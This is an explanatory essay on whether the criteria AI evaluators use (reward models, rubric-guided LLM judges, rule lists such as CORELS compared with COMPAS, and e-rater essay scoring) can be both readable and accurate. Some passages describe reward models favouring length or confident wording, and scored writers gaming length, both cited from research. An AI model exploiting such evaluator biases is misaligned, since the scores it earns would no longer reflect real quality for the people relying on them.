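# Legibility versus accuracy in the criteria AI evaluators use

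## What an evaluator's criteria are and what it takes to audit them

An AI evaluator is a system that gives a score or a verdict to an answer, an essay or a person. Lenders use evaluators to rank loan applicants, testing companies use them to grade essays, and AI developers use them to decide which of a language model's answers to reinforce in training. An evaluator's criteria are whatever its verdict depends on. Sometimes people wrote those criteria down beforehand. In other systems they exist only as numerical weights that a computer adjusted to fit past data. A builder can choose criteria that people are able to read and check, or criteria that best reproduce some target such as human ratings, and the two aims can conflict. (For some decisions, such as refusing credit, European and American law narrows the choice by requiring reasons.)

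### Three kinds of evaluator

The simplest design is a points formula. A lender might add 20 points for each year an applicant has held the same job, subtract 50 for each missed payment, and approve anyone above 600. The inputs are recorded facts and the points are fixed in advance, so anyone with the file can recompute the result by hand. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) note in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* that much research treats short weighted sums like this as the standard example of an interpretable model, but that interpretability also depends on the task and the audience.

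A reward model has no such list. Developers start from a language model, attach a small output layer that produces a single number, and train it on preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which one a person preferred. The number then serves as the training signal for another model, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula:

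$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction. Training adjusts the weights to make the labelled preferences as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. It is about 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two.

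A preference label records which answer won, but not why. If the preferred answer was more accurate, longer and more polite than the other, a single pair can't show which of these qualities decided the choice. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the reward model therefore has to rely on statistical patterns across many similar pairs, and tends to pick up surface features that happen to correlate with winning. Nobody wrote the criteria the model ends up with, and nobody can read them off its weights.

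The remaining design is a judge, a language model that scores or compares answers, usually by following a rubric. A rubric is a written list of criteria, sometimes with weights. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting score as

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $s(c_k, x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ on criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. This is the lender's arithmetic again, with one large difference. The lender takes the number of missed payments from a file, whereas a language model has to produce every input to the rubric's sum. *Judging the Judges* shows how much room that leaves. *Judging the Judges* (2026) paired OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with a DeepSeek model as judges using the same rubrics, and filtered out answers on which the two disagreed. The filter removed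 about a quarter of 25,600 training answers, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.61% of those. Some of the disputed rubric items were perfectly explicit. One required a statement that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should stand, and the answer concluded the opposite. The judges differed in strictness, and strictness appears nowhere in the rubric. By the definition above it is still one of the criteria.

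### Accuracy always has a target

Accuracy is how often an evaluator matches a stated target. The target may be human ratings, another model's scores, a known correct answer, or a later outcome such as whether a borrower repaid. An evaluator can match one of these well and another badly, so a figure like "76% accurate" means little unless the target is named.

The target labels may also be biased. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are judgments made under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. An evaluator that learns this bias matches the labels more closely but becomes less accurate.

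Human ratings can also depend on conventions that the rubric leaves out. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared automated judges with human raters on material that included essays by language learners. Where the meaning of a level seemed to depend on what learners typically write, the judges all gave lower scores than the raters. One plausible reason is that they read the level descriptions literally, though the data could not separate this from shared training habits or a reluctance to award top marks. If literal reading is the cause, a judge can lose accuracy by following the published criteria exactly.

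### The legibility tax

Legibility is how well a person with limited time can read something and find its errors. This definition follows Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), who measured legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* by giving people 45 seconds to judge whether a maths solution was correct. The time limit matters because a patient enough reader could work through almost any formula.

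Kirchner and colleagues use the term "legibility tax" for the accuracy a model gives up when its developers train it to write checkable solutions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, likewise measure the loss from a baseline trained only for correctness. The same idea carries over from solutions to criteria. Let $C$ be all the criteria an evaluator could use and $L$ the subset that people can read and check. Then

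$$\text{legibility tax} = \max_{c \in C} \text{accuracy}(c) - \max_{c \in L} \text{accuracy}(c)$$

This tax cannot be negative when the data are the same and the search is perfect. Every member of $L$ is also a member of $C$, so a search through $C$ can always return the best legible criteria if it finds nothing better. The tax is zero when one of the best sets of criteria is legible. Dziugaite and colleagues derive the result without defining interpretability. They assume only that the candidates can be divided into readable and unreadable ones in a way that does not depend on the training data.

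Builders do not work under those conditions. They fit criteria to a sample and then apply them to new cases, which adds a second source of error. Dziugaite and colleagues split an evaluator's error rate into approximation error, the lowest error that any candidate in the class could achieve, and estimation error, the extra error from choosing a candidate using limited data. Suppose, for illustration, that the best opaque model would err on 20% of cases and the best legible one on 24%. With few training examples, the opaque model might have an estimation error of seven points, because a flexible model can fit accidents of the sample, and the legible one an estimation error of one point. Their error rates on new cases would then be 27% and 25%, so the legible model would be more accurate. With enough data, both estimation errors shrink towards zero and the opaque model regains its four-point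 advantage.

Imperfect search can favor either readable or opaque criteria. Training may stop at an opaque model that is worse than a short list of rules, even though better opaque models exist. But readable criteria can also be harder to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules with the form "all of these conditions hold, or all of those, or all of a third set". Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient procedure can learn good rules of this form in general. Efficient learning becomes possible if the learner may instead return one very long list of conditions, each built from three of the original ones. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 64,000 such combinations, and few people would call the result readable. The legibility requirement here reduces accuracy by more than the formula suggests, because a good readable rule exists but nobody can find it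 in reasonable time.

A negative tax can occur in practice. Leike (2022) mentions in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the essay that Kirchner and colleagues cite for the idea, that training models to be better aligned has sometimes raised their benchmark scores.

Reading an evaluator's criteria can also expose errors that people then fix. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, searched for written rubrics that reproduce the verdicts of reward models at OpenAI. A rubric for a model trained on preferences from a population similar to ordinary ChatGPT users gives concrete output high value "even if minor inaccuracies". A reader can object to that line, but removing it would probably reduce agreement with the users' preferences while improving agreement with the facts. Such a correction need not shrink the tax when the auditor measures accuracy against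 the original labels, but it can reverse the tax when the auditor uses a better target.

### Readable, faithful, sufficient and useful

People who ask for transparent criteria may want any of four things, and an evaluator can have one without the others. Readability, meaning that a person can understand what the criteria say, is the easiest to check.

An evaluator's stated criteria are faithful if they are the ones that produce its verdicts. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an account is to people, and argues that a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it. Since nobody can directly observe why a language model reached its verdict, researchers change something that should not affect the verdict and check whether the output changes. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*,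 Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave model judges pairs of summaries, one from a language model and one from an older extraction program. They kept the texts fixed and varied the labels: no label, the true source, the false source, or an uninformative badge. The judges' verdicts and written reasons shifted substantially towards the labels. Making the judge write down its evidence and lock it before scoring reduced the effect.

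In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) renumbered a rubric without changing its meaning, so that 1 stood for "excellent" instead of 5. They then converted the scores back and compared them with the originals. In 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the scores differed more than they did when the same judge repeated the original task. The numbering evidently affects the scores too, however clear the rubric's wording is.

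Criteria are sufficient when they settle the verdict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which they do not, using two answers that tell someone how to get to campus. Answer A names two travel options and mentions the cost, while answer B picks a single option and stays within 12 words. The rubric lists all four qualities but doesn't specify their relative importance. If each of A's strengths has a weight of 0.35 and each of B's has 0.15, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights gives B the win by the same margin. Any judge that names a winner has therefore added an assumption about which qualities matter more, even if it scored every criterion correctly.

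Criteria are useful if reading them helps people find the evaluator's mistakes. This depends on the readers as much as on the text, so only experiments with people can test it. A loan officer, for example, may understand every line of a points formula and still not notice that one of the weights is far too large.

An audit checks whether an evaluator rewards the right things. A full record is not enough for this, because the auditor also has to understand it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a related distinction for AI agents between auditability, which concerns whether people can reconstruct what an agent did, and legibility, which concerns whether they can understand it. An accuracy test is not enough either, because it compares verdicts with labels and takes the labels as given. An auditor has to be willing to reject some of the labels,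 and needs a standard from outside them to do so.

### An invented example

Suppose three written rules match the human label on 700 of 1,000 preference pairs, and an opaque reward model matches the same 700 and 60 more. If these are the best legible criteria and the best criteria overall, their accuracies are 70% and 76%, and the gap between them, the legibility tax, is six points. Four of those points come from the reward model favouring longer answers, and an auditor might not want to keep them.

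Discarding all 40 length pairs, which are worth four points, would be too hasty, because people sometimes prefer a longer answer for a step the shorter one skipped. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that features such as length are often partly informative about quality. An auditor would have to go back to the pairs. Suppose the longer answer had more substance in 15 of them and only more padding in the other 25. The auditor would then keep 1.5 of the four points. The other 20 pairs, worth two points, have no known explanation. They may reflect flattery or a subtle sense of quality that nobody wrote down. Somewhere between 1.5 and 3.5 of the original six points are therefore worth keeping, and the accuracy figure would be 76% anywhere in that range.

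"Prefer the much longer answer" is also a readable rule. If adding it to the other three recovered the 40 pairs without losing any of the 700, legible criteria would reach 74% and the tax would fall from six points to two. The other four points would then be due to rejecting a criterion that everyone understands but few would defend, rather than to any limit on what people can read.

The auditor could test directly whether the opaque model rewards padding. *One Bias After Another* (2026) did this with school maths questions, making answers wordier without changing their correctness. An older reward model favoured the wordier versions, while some newer ones overcorrected and penalised them.

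Suppose the auditor then removes the preference for length, and agreement with the labels drops from 76% to 72%. The auditor can't tell from that drop whether the repair worked. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of audit data can distinguish a successful repair from one that overcorrects or moves the bias to another feature, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer in the set. In their own experiment, a penalty on length made a language model's answers shorter, but also more confidently worded and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. They recommend using the repaired evaluator to train a model or select new answers, then checking the resulting answers for correctness, length, confidence and flattery. They surveyed 30 published repair methods and found that none had been reported with the evidence needed to certify success.

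## Reoffending scores: short rule lists compared with COMPAS

The invented example assumed that the best readable rules were already known, which is rare in practice. In a real case from criminal justice, researchers searched for the best short list of rules, proved they had found it, and compared it with a commercial score already used in American courts.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) rates a person's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Equivant, formerly Northpointe, sells it for use in bail and parole decisions and keeps the formula secret. The score needs more than 130 inputs, many of them from a survey. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) quotes some of the survey's questions, including whether it is easy to get drugs in the neighbourhood, how often the person has moved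 in the last year, and whether a parent ever went to prison.

The secrecy became a public issue in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica argued that the scores were biased against black defendants. Its reporters could not inspect the formula, so they built a linear model that approximated the scores from age, criminal history, gender and race. Race affected the results of their model, and they concluded that it also affected COMPAS scores. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, object that COMPAS seems to depend nonlinearly on age, and that the evidence for a separate effect of race disappears once an analysis allows for this. If they are right, ProPublica's model approximated the scores but did not calculate them the way COMPAS does. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, still call COMPAS's dependence on race unclear, a question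 that publishing the formula would settle.

Secrecy also makes clerical errors hard to catch. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who co-wrote the rule-list paper, points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-entry surveys will contain a mistake. If the errors are independent, the share is about 73%, compared with about 9% for a score with nine inputs. Rudin adds that experts designed COMPAS by hand, and its documentation suggests that people could read the formula if the company released it. This affects what any comparison can show, because COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, not because it is too complicated to follow, as a neural network is.

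### How CORELS finds a list

CORELS, for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, is the search program that Angelino and colleagues built. A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that applies to a person decides the prediction. CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

$$R = \ell + \lambda K$$

where $\ell$ is the share of training cases the list gets wrong, $K$ is the number of rules, and $\lambda$ is a price per rule. For reoffending the researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.005, so a further rule has to cut the error rate by half a percentage point to earn its place. That is about 31 people in a training set of some 6,200. Take a list of three rules that errs on 34% of cases. Its value is 0.34 + 0.015 = 0.355. A fourth rule that lowered the error to 33.7% would raise the value to 0.357, and CORELS would leave it out. The objective therefore has a small legibility tax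 built in, up to half a point of training accuracy for every rule saved.

The number of possible lists makes the best one hard to find. The Florida data gave 122 candidate conditions, which can form about 25 billion ordered lists of five rules. Angelino and colleagues estimate that checking them all would take nine hours, and that going up to ten rules would take 21 million years. CORELS instead builds lists from the top and discards any beginning that cannot lead to a better list than the best found so far. It can do this because later rules apply only to people whom the earlier rules missed, so no later rule can undo an early mistake. Suppose the best complete list so far has a value of 0.355, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 35% of all the records. Every list that begins with those two rules must have a value of at least 0.35 + 0.01 = 0.36, so CORELS can discard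 them all.

Another shortcut uses people whose recorded features are identical but whose outcomes differ. No rule based on those features can be right about both outcomes, so these cases set a minimum error for any list. CORELS finished in about a minute with this shortcut, but was still far from done after two hours without it.

Once the search is complete, the best list found is provably optimal for the training records, the 122 conditions and the chosen $\lambda$. It may not be the most accurate list on new people, and another readable form, such as a points formula, might do better. But the proof rules out the possibility that the search missed a better list, so if the optimal list had been much less accurate than an opaque model, the cause would have been the limits of short rule lists themselves.

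### The list and its accuracy

Angelino and colleagues used ProPublica's data on people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. They kept the 6,907 records out of 7,214 that had no missing data. The target was a new criminal charge within two years of the assessment, which is not quite the same as a new crime. They divided the records into ten parts and ran ten rounds, each time training on nine parts and testing on the tenth. In seven rounds CORELS returned this list or a close equivalent:

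1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

In the other three rounds the list had one more rule, which extended the second to people aged 23 to 25.

| | Rule list | COMPAS |
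|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Age, sex, prior offences | More than 130 items |
| Mean accuracy on the test parts | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Standard deviation across the ten parts | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |

The half-point difference is far smaller than the variation from one test part to another, so the result is a tie. Angelino and colleagues counted a COMPAS score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. That cut-off treats a 5 the same as a 10, so a judge who wants to rank defendants by risk would need another test. An even shorter list, which doesn't use the defendant's sex, did about as well. It predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three.

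The tie with COMPAS suggests that the long survey adds nothing to yes-or-no accuracy. It is weak evidence about complicated models, since COMPAS may not be one. Better evidence comes from Angelino and colleagues' comparison of rule lists with eight other methods on the same records. These methods included random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The comparison found no statistically significant differences in accuracy, but most of the other methods were given only 13 yes-or-no features, with age already grouped into bands. A flexible model has little to work with in such data, so the result doesn't show how it would perform with exact ages and a full criminal record.

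Being able to read the list is useful because people can easily see what to object to. The list predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will reoffend, but that a woman of the same age with no record and a 40-year-old with three prior offences will not. It does not include the seriousness of the current charge and, according to Rudin, neither does COMPAS. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, though many may not know this.

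The rule lists are readable, but like COMPAS they wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white defendants. None of the lists uses race, even when CORELS was allowed to use it. Angelino and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from age and criminal history, since black defendants in the data were younger on average and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. Anyone who reads a list can see which inputs it uses and argue about whether they are acceptable.

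### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin's general claim is narrower than her essay's title might suggest. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability *necessarily* conflict. She argues that there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers and much simpler ones on properly prepared structured data, meaning tables whose columns each tell you something on their own, such as age or the number of missed payments.

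Rudin's explanation is that finite data allow many models to be almost equally accurate. If the best possible model errs on 33% of cases, a great many others may err on less than 34%, and they will disagree about which people to flag. She calls these models the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. A larger and more varied set is more likely to contain a model simple enough to read. She offers this as a theory that still needs support. One sign of a large set is that very different algorithms perform alike, as they did on the Florida records.

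Large sets of near-equal models are also more likely when the outcome is hard to predict. Every method in the Florida comparison was wrong about a third of the time, and Angelino and colleagues say that justice data do not currently support highly accurate predictions. Simple rules may have tied with more complicated models because the data contained little for a complicated model to find.

Rudin also argues that people can make a model more accurate by acting on what they learn from reading it. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results, finding faults in the data and processing it again produced much larger gains, which a benchmark with fixed data would not measure. The most accurate predictors at the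 end were sparse models, meaning models with few terms.

One of her examples is weaker than others. A neural network for chest x-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which is a clue to the equipment rather than to the patient's lungs. She argues that an interpretable model would have made this impossible to miss, but the researchers who built the network did notice it, so people can sometimes find such errors in an opaque model too.

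Rudin and colleagues concede that there is "almost always a tradeoff of accuracy with sparsity", particularly for extremely small models. They can still deny a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability because they define interpretability by the field of use. A list of four rules may count as interpretable in a courtroom, and a neural network that compares parts of a photograph with stored examples may count in image recognition. But if legibility means that a person with limited time can find the errors, then length matters a great deal and the concession is a large one. They can still claim that some kind of readable model is usually about as accurate as a less readable one, but some of those kinds take much longer to check than a list of four rules.

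### A second test on credit data

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran an Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. One team, which included Rudin, won the FICO Recognition Prize with a model that needed no separate explanation. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes.

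The winning entry was an additive model, which has the general form

$$f(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j)$$

Each input $x_j$, such as the number of late payments, has its own function $g_j$, which can be a curve or a set of steps. A reader can inspect one function at a time and see, for instance, whether the estimated risk falls as late payments increase, which would be suspicious. Checking these functions takes more work than reading the Florida list. The format suits lenders, who have to give reasons when they refuse credit.

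The challenge is useful evidence because its organisers had not expected an interpretable model to compete. But it used only one dataset, and the account comes from a member of a winning team. Like the Florida records, the dataset is also a table of features that people had already chosen for being meaningful, which favours interpretable models.

Rudin proposes a rule that would produce more evidence comparing black boxes with interpretable models. Any organisation introducing a black box for high-stakes decisions would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A stronger version would ban the black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Even the weaker version would force someone to try an interpretable model, and buyers would learn how much accuracy, if any, they would lose by choosing it.

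### The case for a real cost

The classic statement of the opposing view is *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, a 2001 essay by the statistician Leo Breiman, who had developed random forests. Breiman described one culture that assumes a fairly simple model of how the data arose and estimates its parameters, and another that treats the process as unknown and judges an algorithm by its predictions on new cases. He sided with the second and held that accurate prediction generally requires more complex methods. He also valued understanding, and Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, cite him for the view that the field has two goals, prediction and information. But he thought a simple model that predicts badly is also an unreliable source of information, because it probably describes the process poorly.

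Rudin and colleagues trace the idea of many near-equal models to the same essay, and the idea can support either side of the debate. If ten equally accurate lists use ten different sets of factors, a criminologist learns little about why people reoffend from reading one of them. But an auditor who wants to know what this evaluator does to the people it scores can get a complete answer from the list in use, even if the other nine would have predicted as well.

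Bertsimas and colleagues replace the yes-or-no dispute with a price curve. They treat reading a model as a series of steps, such as adding or changing one coefficient at a time, and they penalise a model whose intermediate steps make poor predictions. For each level of interpretability they then look for the most accurate model available. Their small example estimates a child's age from height and weight, two measurements that are strongly correlated. The best linear formula is

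$$\text{age} = 2.12 \times \text{height} - 0.94 \times \text{weight}$$

in rescaled units, with a mean squared error of 0.25. The minus sign is confusing, because heavier children tend to be older. It is there to correct for the large coefficient on height. A modeller could instead choose the best coefficient for height alone, which gives an error of 0.42, and then add the best correction for weight without touching the first number. Each step now makes sense on its own, but the final error is 0.39. Both formulas have two terms, so counting terms would show no difference in readability, and yet the more intuitive construction costs 0.14.

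Simplicity sacrificed less accuracy on real data. Bertsimas and colleagues started from a model that predicted the average test scores of Californian schools from one feature, the share of pupils with subsidised lunches. Its error was 0.122, and the best achievable was 0.095. Four readable steps added district income, the share of English learners and spending per pupil, and reduced the error to 0.097. Only the last 0.002 would have required a less orderly model. However, all the candidates were linear, so these figures measure the accuracy lost to simplicity among readable models and exclude whatever a neural network might have gained.

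The formal work by Dziugaite and colleagues helps to predict when requiring a legible model will greatly reduce accuracy. Estimation error usually shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training cases and $C$ is the capacity of the class of models, roughly how wide a range of patterns it can fit. Small classes therefore have an advantage when data are scarce. When a class contains a model that makes almost no mistakes, its estimation error can shrink much faster, in proportion to $C/m$.

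Ignoring constants, with 10,000 cases and a capacity of 4 for short rule lists and 100 for an opaque class, the slow rate gives estimation errors of 2% for the lists and 10% for the opaque class. If the opaque class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error drops to 1%, below the lists' 2%. The slow rate applies to reoffending because nobody predicts it well. On tasks where a complicated model can be almost always right, readable rules lose their advantage in estimation error and still have error from any patterns they can't express.

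### Recent comparisons

Some researchers still believe in a general trade-off. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes accuracy and explainability as generally moving in opposite directions, and illustrates this with a chart. Rudin had complained about a similar chart, from the American defence research agency DARPA, that had no units on its axes and no data behind it.

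*XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven tabular datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against missed cases and gives every class equal weight. On five of the datasets, the better of two traditional readable models, logistic regression and a decision tree, came within about four points of the best black box. On the other two, it fell short by 10 and 19 points. These results are consistent with Rudin's "often", but they show that simple models don't always keep up on tables. The paper's own model, a neural network built to have interpretable internal features, did much better on those two datasets, trailing the best black box by about six points on one and less than one point on the other. F1 scores don't measure whether a person in a hurry could find an error in such a network.

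*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, covering 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. It compares readable methods only with one another, so its results do not measure the gap to black boxes. When the task was to predict a number, the ranking was stable, with explainable boosting machines (a modern kind of additive model) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, at the top. When the task was to choose between two categories, as in predicting reoffending, no method led consistently, and the properties of a dataset gave little guidance about which would win. If one readable method does badly, another may do better, so a single failure is weak evidence against readable methods in general. The "interpretability tax" that the paper reports is longer training time, especially for methods that search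 for very compact models.

### From tables to free text

Rudin's argument depends on the data having meaningful features. Rudin and colleagues distinguish tabular data from raw data such as images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word is of little use on its own, and they acknowledge that neural networks currently have the advantage on raw data. Rudin and Carlson advise trying several methods when the features are meaningful and choosing the simplest if they perform similarly. For raw data, they suggest considering a neural network.

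The case for interpretable models extends to raw data, but its main evidence there comes from images. One network identifies a bird by matching its head, throat and feathers to stored examples from photographs of known species, and it is about as accurate as the opaque network it is based on. An essay has no obvious equivalent of a patch of feathers, because two passages can share most of their words and still differ in whether the argument holds.

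The New York project shows one way round the problem. Over several rounds, its analysts turned messy records, including free-text trouble tickets, into meaningful features that a sparse model could use. The same could work for an evaluator of essays or chatbot answers. For example, a rule list might reject an answer if it contains a factual error or skips a necessary step, and otherwise accept it. Anyone can understand those rules, but deciding whether an answer skips a necessary step takes more judgment than counting prior offences, which a court clerk can do. If a language model makes that judgment, the rules are clear but the way the model assesses the features is opaque. If it judges each of three such features correctly nine times in ten, and its errors are independent, at least one feature will be wrong in 27% of answers, and these errors won't be visible in the rules.

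Human ratings of text do support Rudin's argument in one way, because people often disagree about which of two answers is better, and noisy labels tend to leave many models nearly tied in accuracy. Some of those models could be short rule lists. But a rule list can only use features that somebody has thought to define, so even the best search will produce a list that misses any quality those features don't capture.

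People being scored can also change text more easily than a criminal record. Defenders of secret models argue that publishing the criteria invites gaming. Rudin replies that a score open to gaming was probably badly designed, since raising a well-designed credit score should require becoming more creditworthy. Her reply is persuasive for the Florida list, because defendants can't change their age or erase a prior offence. But a writer controls every word of an essay and can make it longer if the list rewards length.

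## Automated essay scoring: weights set by statistics or by writing experts

Testing researchers have scored essays from measurable features since the 1960s. Ellis Page, who built the first such program, separated the qualities a teacher cares about, such as apt diction, from stand-ins that a computer can count, such as the share of uncommon words. Each stand-in also needs a weight. A statistical procedure can choose the weights that best reproduce human scores, or experts can choose weights they are willing to defend. *Toward More Substantively Meaningful Automated Essay Scoring* (Ben-Simon and Bennett, 2007) compared the two approaches using e-rater, a program owned by Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for graduate school applicants and the TOEFL test of English.

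### How e-rater scores an essay

*Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version of the program with ten features. Four are rates of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics (such as spelling) and style (such as repeating a word too often). An organisation feature compares the essay with a five-paragraph model that has an introduction, three supported main points and a conclusion. A development feature is the average length of those elements in the essay. Two measure how rare and how long the words are, and the last two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of essays on the same topic that people have scored.

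The program converts each feature into a distance from the average essay, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = a + b\sum_j w_j\,\frac{x_j - m_j}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j$ is the essay's value on feature $j$, $m_j$ and $s_j$ are that feature's mean and standard deviation across essays, and $w_j$ is its weight. The constants $a$ and $b$ give the scores the same mean and spread as human scores. The weights are as easy to read as those in a lender's points formula. The feature values are harder to check, because they depend on statistical models trained on edited text and annotated essays to identify errors and main points.

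Developers usually find the weights by regression on human scores, but Attali and Burstein wanted people to be able to set them. They explain that with dozens of overlapping features, statistical fitting may give a feature a positive weight on one topic and a negative weight on another, and that users find such models hard to understand. In tests on more than 25,000 essays, scores from fixed weights agreed with human ratings about as well as scores from weights fitted separately to each of 64 topics. But the fixed weights were averages of fitted ones, so the result is only weak evidence of how well weights would work if experts chose them using their own judgment.

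### Agreement and validity

The usual target is a human rating. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, found that the commonest measure of success is quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of essays that got score $i$ from the person and $j$ from the program. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them awards each score. A two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. If the average squared difference is 0.6 and chance would produce 2.4, kappa is 0.75. According to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), testing programmes generally accept values above 0.70 and regard values above 0.80 as strong.

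Automated scores can agree closely with human scores without being valid, that is, without meaning what their users take them to mean. Attali and Burstein concede that a program counting only the words in an essay could agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, but they say it would clearly not be valid. They want evidence about the scoring process and how the scores relate to other measures of writing.

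The analysis used almost 2,000 students who had each written two essays. E-rater's scores on the two essays correlated at 0.59, and the average scores of two human raters correlated at 0.58. After a correction for random error, the correlation between e-rater and human scores was 0.97. This is good evidence that the program ranks ordinary students much as people do, but it doesn't show that the rankings would still agree if students set out to raise their scores.

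### Two committees set the weights

Ben-Simon and Bennett used essays from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), an American programme of school tests. In 2002, 1,255 eighth-graders typed one informative and one persuasive essay, and human raters scored them from 1 to 6. The researchers used 250 of the students to fit the models and the other 1,005 to test them. They compared three approaches:

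- **Statistical selection and weighting.** An older e-rater computed about 60 linguistic features, and regression picked a subset and its weights.
- **Fixed features with statistical weights.** A newer e-rater used 12 features with a clearer link to good writing. Regression set the weights, except that essay length had a fixed weight of 30%, ETS's usual default at the time.
- **Fixed features with expert weights.** Two committees, each with five teachers, education officials and academics, chose weights for the same 12 features.

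Each committee met separately for a day and began by weighting five broad dimensions of writing, before its members saw how e-rater measured them. The two sets of averages differed by only 3 or 4 points per dimension, while both were 17 to 21 points away from the statistical weights. Members then learned which features stood for each dimension. Committee 1 also saw the statistical weights before making its final choice, and committee 2 did not. The weights for the informative essay, in percent, changed as follows:

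| Dimension | Statistical | Committee 1, first → final | Committee 2, first → final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar, usage, mechanics, style | 43 | 13 → 25 | 16 → 23 |
| Organisation and development | 14 | 37 → 24 | 36 → 29 |
| Topical vocabulary | 6 | 28 → 19 | 35 → 40 |
| Word complexity | 8 | 11 → 13 | 9 → 6 |
| Essay length | 30 | 11 → 19 | 4 → 2 |

The choice of weights can determine whether an essay scores above or below average. If each dimension is treated as a single number, an essay that is one standard deviation longer than average, one standard deviation below average on topical vocabulary, and average on everything else scores 0.30 − 0.06 = +0.24 with the statistical weights. The same essay scores 0.02 − 0.40 = −0.38 with Committee 2's final weights.

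Both committees moved weight from organisation to grammar after learning that e-rater recognised only the five-paragraph model. They moved in opposite directions on length and topical vocabulary, with committee 1 moving towards the statistical weights. Committee 1's average distance from those weights fell from about 19 points to 11, while committee 2's went from 21 to 20. With only two committees, the experiment can't show whether committee 1 treated the statistical weights as evidence about what works or its members simply anchored on the numbers.

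The averages also hide disagreement. In committee 2, members' weights for organisation ranged from 0 to 50. Some members gave extra weight to features they found tolerable in order to reduce the influence of the ones they disliked most, so the final weights reflect opinions of e-rater as well as of good writing.

### What expert weights did to the scores

The table gives correlations for the 1,005 test students, with the informative essay first and the persuasive essay second. The other NAEP writing comes from 687 of these students, who had written on different topics for different raters. The figures for agreement between two human raters come from about 250 essays of each kind.

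| Correlation with | Human rater | Statistical selection and weights | Fixed features, statistical weights | Committee 1 | Committee 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human rating | .78 / .87 | .66 / .69 | .67 / .72 | .66 / .73 | .59 / .68 |
| Other NAEP writing | .52 / .56 | .46 / .47 | .49 / .53 | .49 / .53 | .44 / .52 |
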